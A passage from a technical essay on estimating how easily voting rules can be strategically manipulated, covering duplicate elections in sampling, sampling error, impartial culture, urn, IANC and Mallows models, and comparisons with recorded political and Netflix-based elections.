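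Ignoring the voters' names raises the expected number of matching pairs only to about 32. Ignoring the candidates' names as well makes repeats very common with four voters, but there are only two or three matching pairs on average with eight voters and practically none with 16 or more. Even if all 1,000 four-voter elections had been the same under this definition, they would account for only about 1,000 repeats.

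Treating elections as duplicates when their sorted scores match gives a much closer estimate. Under impartial culture, each candidate's score stays near the average, so the same few lists of scores recur. With 128 voters and four candidates, the average score is 192 and the standard deviation is 12.6. A normal approximation predicts about 2,600 different lists across the six electorate sizes, compared with the 2,771 elections in the table. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the actual criterion for duplicates may have been slightly narrower.

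This also explains the urn model's smaller losses with four candidates. With 128 voters and b = 1, copying raises the standard deviation of the scores from 12.6 to about 102. Many more lists of scores are then likely to occur, so 1,000 draws repeat them less often.

With eight or more candidates, most of the urn's repeats probably come from unanimous elections. At b = 1 an election with n voters is unanimous with probability of about 1/n. The expected number among 6,000 draws is therefore

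1,000 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128) ≈ 492.

All unanimous elections of the same size have the same sorted scores, so only the first at each size is new. We should therefore expect about 486 repeats for each number of candidates. The numbers missing are 499, 498, 468, 506 and 429, an average of 480. The 429 is lower than chance would usually produce, but the total is close to the estimate.

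The counts of repeats also suggest that Davies and colleagues had the coalition always back the candidate with the lowest score. If they had instead chosen the candidate at random, and counted two unanimous elections as different when that candidate held a different place in the common ranking, there would have been only about 200 repeats with 128 candidates, not 429. In the 2011 paper's example of an election where LSLG beats LSLA, the scores run from highest to lowest and the coalition backs the last candidate, which is consistent with this but does not settle it.

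### How deleting repeats changes a frequency

When a program draws elections independently, likely elections come up more often, and those repetitions are necessary for estimating frequencies. A quarter of four-voter urn elections with b = 1 and many candidates are unanimous, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 250 unanimous elections. Deleting 249 of them as duplicates would make unanimity look very rare.

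Deleting duplicate elections can even change which of two rules looks safer from manipulation. One example has three candidates and four voters under impartial culture. Tied candidates share the win, and voters compare sets of winners by their worst members first.

Under plurality, a voter can manipulate only if the first places split 2–1–1. Suppose a has two first places, and b and c have one each. If the voter who put b first ranks bca, voting for c produces a tie between a and c, which this voter prefers to a win for a. Likewise, the voter who put c first can manipulate by voting for b if their ranking is cba. The split has probability 4/9, and at least one of these two voters has the required ranking with probability 3/4, so the index is 1/3.

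Under antiplurality there are two ways to manipulate:

- All four voters rank the same candidate last, which leaves the other two tied. Any voter can then elect their favourite by ranking the other tied candidate last. This has probability 1/27.
- The last places split 3–1–0. If c has three, b has one and a has none, a wins, but a voter who ranks bac can put a last and create a tie between a and b. The split has probability 8/27, and at least one of the three voters who rank c last has this ranking with probability 7/8.

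The total is 8/27, or 29.6%, so plurality is slightly easier to manipulate.

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 of these elections and deletes every election that matches an earlier one after renaming voters and candidates. Only 24 classes exist, and even the rarest should appear four or five times, so the researcher will almost always be left with exactly 24 elections. A voter can manipulate plurality in five of them (20.8%) and antiplurality in nine (37.5%), which reverses the order of the rules. Drawing a million elections would not change these estimates, because the same 24 would remain.

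The success rates in the Borda study also leave out the repeats. With four candidates under impartial culture, REVERSE found a smallest coalition in 2,611 of the 2,771 distinct elections and LSLG in 2,573. This gap of 38 elections is much smaller than the 3,229 repeats, so we can't tell which method succeeds more often on elections drawn from impartial culture. In the urn experiment with 128 candidates, REVERSE succeeded 3,593 times and LSLG 1,704 times. Only 429 elections are missing there, so including them could not reverse the gap of 1,889.

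Deleting duplicates also gives the four-candidate elections less weight in the overall averages. They make up a sixth of the impartial-culture draws but only 8.5% of the elections in the results. Giving each of the six candidate counts equal weight would raise REVERSE's overall success rate from 74.9% to 76.7%, and LSLG's from 83.0% to 83.9%.

Davies and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to remove repeats: they also wanted to know whether REVERSE ever finds a smaller coalition than LSLA, and solving the same problem again does not help find a counterexample. If sorted scores define the problem, 1,000 elections with four candidates and four voters contain at most 76 different problems. A program can serve both purposes by solving each distinct election once and recording how often it came up. The number of distinct elections then shows how many different cases the test covers, and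 weighting each result by its count gives the algorithm's success rate.

### How accurate 1,000 draws are

If an event has probability p, its observed frequency in N independent elections has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For 1,000 elections this is at most 1.6 percentage points, and 0.7 points when p is 5%. N is the total number of draws, including those that repeat an earlier election.

In the four-voter example, plurality's true index is 3.7 points higher than antiplurality's. With a separate sample of 1,000 elections for each rule, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the experiment would rank the rules in the wrong order about 4% of the time. With 100,000 elections for each rule, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and a wrong order becomes practically impossible. Drawing more elections reduces sampling error but does not remove the error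 caused by deleting repeated elections.

The formula is no help when an event never occurs, because it gives an estimated standard error of zero. We can instead calculate an upper limit for p. The chance of seeing no event in 1,000 draws is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. In general, this limit is close to 3/N for N draws.

LSLA found a smallest coalition in all 2,771 distinct four-candidate elections under impartial culture. If the deleted elections had the same scores as ones it solved, it would have succeeded on all 6,000 draws. Its failure rate, averaged over the six electorate sizes, would then probably be below 0.05%. This limit applies only to impartial culture, because elections on which LSLA fails might be very unlikely there but common in another kind of electorate.

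### Giving every class the same weight

Some researchers deliberately count each class of elections once. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil's model, impartial, anonymous and neutral culture (IANC), makes all classes equally likely. Two profiles belong to the same class if renaming the voters (hence "anonymous") and the candidates (hence "neutral") turns one into the other.

With three candidates and four voters there are 1,296 profiles and 126 voting situations. The situations form more than 21 classes, because not every class contains six situations, one for each way of renaming the candidates. Some classes are smaller because certain renamings leave a situation unchanged. If two voters rank abc and two rank bac, for instance, swapping a and b gives the same situation.

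The number of classes is the average, over the six renamings, of the number of situations each leaves unchanged. Changing no names leaves all 126 unchanged. Each of the three swaps leaves six unchanged, and each of the two rotations leaves none, because four voters can't be divided into three equal groups. The average is (126 + 3 × 6)/6, or 24.

The unanimous class contains six profiles, and the largest contains 144. Grouping the classes by the size of their voting blocs shows how the weights change.

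| Blocs among four voters, three candidates | Classes | Profiles | IC | IAC | IANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different rankings | 4 | 360 | 27.8% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 10 | 720 | 55.6% | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 90 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| 3 and 1 | 5 | 120 | 9.3% | 23.8% | 20.8% |
| Unanimous | 1 | 6 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

IANC gives elections in which voters agree far more weight than impartial culture does. In *The Difference Between Manipulability Indexes in IC and IANC Models*, Veselova (2012) measured how this affects the Nitzan–Kelly index of four rules with three candidates and 3 to 10 voters. Approval voting was the second least manipulable of the four under impartial culture but the most manipulable under IANC, while plurality ranked as less manipulable under IANC than under impartial culture. Black's rule was the least manipulable under both models.

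In Veselova's version of approval voting, every voter approves the same number of candidates. With three candidates, approving two is the same as antiplurality, and approving one would be plurality. The reversal is therefore the same as in the four-voter example, which we can now extend to IAC.

| Nitzan–Kelly index, three candidates, four voters | IC | IAC | IANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 33.3% | 21.4% | 20.8% |
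| Antiplurality | 29.6% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Veselova explains that the profiles in which a voter can manipulate approval voting often belong to small classes. This also happens in the example, where antiplurality is manipulable in every election in which all voters rank the same candidate last. These elections make up only 3.7% of the profiles but three of the 24 classes.

IANC's results here are close to IAC's and sometimes identical. When n and m! have no common factor, as with three candidates and 5 or 7 voters, every class contains exactly m! voting situations, so any result that doesn't depend on the candidates' names has the same probability under both models. Veselova's reversal therefore comes largely from the difference between impartial culture and the urn with one extra copy. It agrees with the earlier finding that 2-approval has the highest index under IAC.

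Eğecioğlu and Giritligil say that voters are at least as dependent on one another under IANC as under IAC. The four-voter case is a small counterexample if we measure dependence by how often two voters hold the same ranking, which is 27.1% of the time under IANC and 28.6% under IAC.

The number of candidates affects how much the choice of model can matter. With three candidates and four voters, the probability of an event that doesn't depend on the names of voters or candidates can differ by as much as 25 percentage points between impartial culture and IANC. With many candidates and few voters, nearly every voter has a different ranking, so nearly all profiles belong to classes of the largest possible size, m!·n!, and weighting the classes equally changes the probabilities little.

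Veselova studied elections with up to 10 voters and concludes that the difference is almost zero for six or more candidates. This is slightly too strong for six candidates. With 10 voters, the largest possible difference is still about 5.7 points for six candidates, and it falls to about 0.9 points for seven.

If voters choose rankings independently and uniformly, a class with 144 profiles is 24 times as likely as one with six, and an estimate of frequency should reflect that. Veselova argues for IANC because it avoids counting profiles of the same type twice, but its equal weights make more sense when the aim is to cover every kind of election. In experiments by Sertel and Giritligil, people looked at the preferences of an imaginary electorate and said which candidate should win. Such a study should include every relevant pattern of preferences, however few profiles produce it.

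### Listing every class instead of sampling

When there are few enough classes, a program can avoid both duplicates and sampling error by testing one election from every class and multiplying each result by the probability of the class. Under impartial culture, that probability is the number of profiles in the class divided by (m!)ⁿ. For an urn, the program uses the earlier formula for the probability of a profile. The test for manipulation doesn't depend on b, so one pass through the classes gives the exact index at every value of b.

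With three candidates, there are 222 classes for eight voters, 54,177 for 30 and about 16 million for 100, and an ordinary computer can list them all. Four candidates and eight voters give 329,214. With five candidates, the number rises from 1.9 million for five voters to 2 trillion for ten, so sampling becomes the only practical choice. Boehmer and colleagues describe elections with up to 30 candidates and 30 voters as small, and note that researchers often choose them because the problems they study are hard to compute. Most of these sizes have far too many classes to list.

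Sampling from IANC itself takes more care, because drawing random profiles favours the large classes. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil use a method by Dixon and Wilf, which draws a profile together with a renaming of voters and candidates that leaves it unchanged. With two candidates and three voters, for example, the two unanimous profiles form one class, and six renamings leave each unchanged, which makes 12 pairs. The other six profiles form the other class, and two renamings leave each unchanged, which also makes 12. Every class always has the same number of pairs, so drawing a pair uniformly gives each class the same chance.

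Testing one election per class works only if the voting rule also ignores candidates' names. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically does not, because renaming the candidates can change who wins a tie. If the question is whether a coalition can elect a particular candidate, two elections are equivalent only when the renaming also maps the chosen candidate in one to the chosen candidate in the other. In either case, the program can list voting situations instead. With m candidates, there are at most m! times as many voting situations as classes.

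## The random models compared with recorded elections

Testing every class of elections removes sampling error, but the result is still a frequency under a random model. How well that frequency applies to real elections depends on how closely real votes resemble the votes the model generates.

### Near-ties and identical ballots

Under impartial culture with three candidates and 10,000 voters, each candidate gets a third of the first-place votes, give or take about half a percentage point. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, object that real plurality elections look nothing like this. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that even a slight general preference for one candidate would remove these near-ties.

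Majority cycles are also much rarer in recorded preferences than under impartial culture. Durand uses two collections of recorded preferences, one from American political elections and one from film ratings. In each, more than 99% of the elections have a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture with five candidates and a very large electorate, there is no Condorcet winner 25% of the time.

Researchers who use impartial culture rarely claim that it is realistic. Pritchard and Wilson chose it as a stress test. Boehmer and colleagues call it "highly unrealistic" but still accept it as a common benchmark, because it has no parameters and everyone who uses it draws from the same distribution. Under either justification, a high manipulation rate doesn't show that voters could often manipulate real elections, though a low rate is reassuring if the model really is a hard test of the rule in question.

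The urn model rarely produces near-ties, but its voters agree in an implausible way. With ten candidates and b = 0.05, about one pair of voters in 21 submits identical rankings, although there are 3.6 million possible rankings. Real voters who share a favourite usually differ further down a long ballot. The rankings of different blocs of identical voters are also unrelated in the urn model, whereas we would expect supporters of two left-wing parties to rank each other's candidates fairly high.

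Neither model has matched election data well. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith cite work by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who found little support in recorded votes for the usual random models.

### A distance between elections

Each of these objections concerns one feature of an election. The map of elections by Szufa and colleagues compares elections more broadly by placing similar ones close together on a plane.

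To compare two elections, a program first records what share of the voters put each candidate in each place. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between each candidate's list of shares in one election and each candidate's list in the other. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one list into the other, where moving a share s by k places counts as s × k. Finally, the program pairs the candidates of the two elections so that the sum of the distances is as small as possible, regardless of the candidates' names. Dividing this sum by its largest possible value, (m² − 1)/3 for m candidates, gives a distance between 0 and 1.

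The two earlier elections in which 60 of 100 voters rank abc are at different distances from a unanimous election for abc. If the other 40 voters rank cba, 40% of the electorate moves a by two places, which adds 0.8 to the total. Candidate c also adds 0.8 and b adds nothing, so the total is 1.6 out of a possible 8/3, a distance of 0.6. If the other 40 voters rank acb, 40% of the electorate moves b and c by one place each, and the distance is only 0.3.

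Four artificial elections serve as reference points. In "identity", all voters agree, and in "uniformity", every candidate takes every place equally often. These two are at distance 1, the maximum. In "antagonism", half of the voters rank the candidates in the opposite order to the other half. In "stratification", voters agree only on which half of the candidates is better. When there are many candidates, antagonism is about 0.75 from identity and 0.5 from uniformity, and stratification is about 0.5 from identity and 0.75 from uniformity.

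A program draws the map by treating the distances as springs between points and moving the points until the springs are as relaxed as possible. A flat map can't preserve every distance, but the main map, which includes 480 randomly generated elections, comes close, with a correlation of 0.98 between the distances on the map and the calculated ones.

### Where the models and the recorded elections fall

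Impartial-culture elections lie in a small area next to uniformity. Urn elections form a path from uniformity to identity as b rises, and we can estimate where each value of b falls on it. If we match each candidate with its place in the largest bloc's ranking, that bloc adds nothing to the distance from identity. The other blocs' rankings are unrelated to this one and are at distance 1 from it on average. The average distance from identity is therefore at most one minus the largest bloc's average share.

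| Many candidates, very large electorate | Average share of the largest bloc | Average distance from identity, at most |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |
| b = 0.15 | 25% | 0.75 |
| b = 0.5 | 48% | 0.52 |
| b = 1 | 62% | 0.38 |

Szufa and colleagues drew b at random from a distribution whose median is about 0.5. About half of their urn elections were closer to uniformity than to identity, which fits the table.

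The map of recorded elections uses 121 contests with at least ten candidates, taken from 11 datasets that include Irish and Glasgow elections, figure skating, the Tour de France and a survey about sushi. Each contest was reduced to the ten candidates with the best average positions, and 15 samples of 100 ballots were drawn from each dataset. Apart from several sporting contests, all the samples were closer to uniformity than to identity, and recorded elections rarely fall near antagonism.

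Elections from the Mallows model, which spreads voters around one central ranking, lie among the recorded elections, while urn elections are further away on average. Szufa and colleagues looked for the Mallows setting closest to each group of recorded elections. For political elections, the best setting is about three quarters of the way from identity to uniformity, and its elections are on average 0.15 away from the recorded ones. The average distance is 0.20 for surveys and 0.27 for sport. They did not fit the urn model this way, but judging by the table, b would have to be about 0.15 or less for urn elections to be as far from identity as the political elections are.

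Some of these positions partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. In a survey about cities, people ranked only their six favourites and a program filled in the remaining places largely at random, which is partly why the survey is next to impartial culture. The figure-skating contests had about nine judges each, so a sample of 100 ballots repeats each judge's ranking about 11 times.

The distance also doesn't register identical ballots, whose frequency is the urn's most artificial feature, so the map makes the urn look more realistic than it is. Suppose three voters rank abcd, acbd and dbca in one election, and abcd, abcd and dcba in another. Every candidate takes each place equally often in both, so the distance is zero, even though only the second election has identical ballots. An urn with b = 0.15 and the Mallows model fitted to political elections are about equally far from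 identity, but about one pair of voters in eight has identical ballots in the urn, compared with fewer than one pair in a million in the Mallows model.

A finer distance would detect this. It matches the voters in two elections as well as the candidates, and counts the pairs of candidates that each voter ranks in the opposite order from their match. Szufa and colleagues would have preferred it, but making a map with it took several weeks on a computing cluster, even for elections with ten candidates and 50 voters.

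### Published settings on one scale

Boehmer and colleagues found 20 conference papers that used the urn model. Typical settings were b = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, or ten extra copies per draw. The next table converts several published settings to b.

| Source | Published setting | b | Chance that the second voter copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | m! extra copies | 1 | 50% |
| *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* | b = 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
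| *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, three candidates | 10 extra copies | 1.67 | 63% |
| The same, five candidates | 10 extra copies | 0.083 | 7.7% |
| The same, ten candidates | 10 extra copies | 0.000003 | 0.0003% |
| Szufa and colleagues | random | median 0.5 | 33% at the median |

At b = 1, urn elections are usually more than halfway to identity, while most recorded elections are less than halfway. The map therefore supports using much less copying than earlier studies did, as *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* does. Ten extra copies can be a lot of copying or very little, depending on the number of candidates.

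Drawing b at random covers the whole path, but it makes averages hard to interpret. Szufa and colleagues used a gamma distribution with shape 0.8 and scale 1, which puts about 10% of the draws below 0.05 and 28% above 1. An average over these draws combines nearly unanimous elections with nearly uniform ones in proportions that the researcher chose. Grouping the results by b would avoid this problem.

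### Walsh's resampled ballots

Walsh's STV search easily handled recorded votes from two sources. Ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and members of a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine, had ranked the applicants. In the NASA elections, the chance that one voter could elect a randomly chosen candidate was similar to the chance under impartial culture.

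Ten ballots are very few to sample elections from. For elections with up to ten voters, Walsh took a random subset of the ballots. With eight voters and all 32 trajectories, there are only 45 possible subsets, so a sample of 1,000 elections repeats them many times. For larger elections, Walsh drew from the ten ballots with replacement. With 128 voters, each original ballot appears about 13 times, give or take three or four. The electorate therefore always has about ten blocs of similar size, unlike an urn election and probably unlike a real electorate of 128 people.

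To get more than 32 candidates, Walsh duplicated the trajectories and let each voter order the duplicates at random. With 128 candidates there are four copies of each trajectory, so at most 40 candidates can be ranked first by any voter. That alone could make the search easy, as it probably does in the urn model. The experiment shows that these ballots are easy to manipulate or to prove safe, but it is weak evidence about recorded elections in general.

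### Manipulation rates in larger collections

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 voting rules on three-candidate elections from six sources: two surveys, two spatial models, IAC and impartial culture. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points in a space, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. Apart from rules that let a single voter decide, the rules most resistant to coalitions were Hare's procedure and its Condorcet variant, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Hare winner otherwise. They describe their results as highly robust across the six sources. This is good evidence for Hare's procedure, but not every comparison of rules is as robust. Antiplurality, as shown earlier, had opposite rankings under impartial culture and IAC.

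Durand's collections allow tests with up to 11 candidates. One contains 162 political elections recorded by FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked voting. The other contains 2,243 elections built from Netflix ratings, in which the candidates are films and the voters are users who rated all of them. Mattei and colleagues, who derived several million elections from the same ratings, argue that these users, unlike people answering a survey, have a reason to be sincere.

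Both collections contain incomplete rankings. Many political ballots list only a few candidates, and Durand's program orders the rest at random. It also breaks ties between equally rated films at random, and with more than five films and only five possible ratings, every user has at least one tie. Repeating these random completions produced 10,044 political profiles and 11,215 film profiles. The repetition averages out the random choices but doesn't add elections. A manipulation rate near 50%, estimated from 162 elections, has a standard error of about four percentage points, however often the program completes the ballots.

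A simple way to compare the random models with recorded elections is to count how often more than half the voters rank one candidate first. Neither plurality nor Hare's procedure can be manipulated in such elections.

| Source | Some candidate has over half the first places |
|---|---|
| Impartial culture, five candidates | 0% |
| Urn with b = 0.05, five candidates | 1% |
| Urn with b = 0.1, five candidates | 10% |
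| Urn with b = 0.2, five candidates | 31% |
| Urn with b = 1, five candidates | 84% |
| Film ratings, 3 to 11 candidates | 5% |
| Political elections, 3 to 11 candidates | 37% |

The urn figures are for very large electorates and follow from the model's limiting shares. The comparison is rough because the recorded elections have different numbers of candidates, and random tie-breaking probably lowers the figure for films, but both collections still fall well short of b = 1. A coalition can manipulate plurality in at most 16% of large five-candidate elections at b = 1, and in nearly all of them under impartial culture. By the same reasoning, the rate for the recorded elections could be as high as 63% for politics and 95% for films. An experiment at b = 1 could therefore make plurality look much harder to manipulate than it is.

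Hare's procedure does far better than these limits require. A coalition can manipulate it in less than 12% of the film elections, whatever the number of candidates. In an earlier study, Durand found that super Condorcet winners are common in recorded elections and explain most of this resistance.

Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner vary more. None of them can be manipulated if, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters prefer the winner to both, because no coalition backing one rival can then make the winner appear to lose to the other. This condition holds in 41% of the political elections and 7% of the film elections. Black's rule is manipulable in nearly all the others, so its rates of manipulability are close to 59% and 93%.

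With five or more candidates, antiplurality's rate was among the highest in both collections and close to the maximum. Random completion may explain part of this in the political elections, because it puts the candidates a voter left unranked in the last places. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because film users rated every candidate.

The political elections were much less manipulable overall than the film elections, but the order of the voting rules by manipulability was very similar in the two collections. Durand's results for five candidates are therefore better evidence of how the rules rank than of how often a given rule would be manipulable in a new electorate.

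### What a paper should report

Of the 130 papers on ranked ballots that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed, 54.6% used impartial culture, 28.5% the Mallows model, 20% a spatial model and 15.3% the urn. Szufa and colleagues note that about half of such papers used only one source of data. For researchers who want generally realistic elections without a particular setting in mind, Boehmer and colleagues suggest the Mallows model, spatial models with two or more dimensions, and urns with fairly little copying. They also advise looking at pictures of individual elections from any new source. In these pictures, each distinct ballot is a disc sized by the number of voters who cast it, so the urn's blocs would be immediately visible.

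Whatever sources a researcher chooses, readers need certain details to interpret a manipulation rate or compare it with another:

- The numbers of candidates and voters behind each result, because a range such as "up to 128" hides differences between sizes.
- The urn's setting as b, along with the number of extra copies for at least one number of candidates, since α can mean either.
- Who manipulates and what counts as success. If the goal is to elect a chosen candidate, the paper should explain how the program chooses that candidate and whether it includes elections that the candidate has already won.
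- The treatment of ties, including how voters compare sets of tied winners.
- The number of independent draws, the sampling error, and the definition of a duplicate if the researcher removed any.
- For recorded votes, the number of original elections, how the researcher selected them, and how a program completed or resampled the ballots.
- The share of elections that the program could not decide. For Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner, this was about 5% in Durand's study.

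Under plurality with three candidates, 100 voters and an urn with one extra copy per draw (b = 1/6), at least one voter can gain by acting alone in 4.2% of elections. This is an exact count, which assumes that tied candidates share the win and that voters compare sets of winners by their worst member first.
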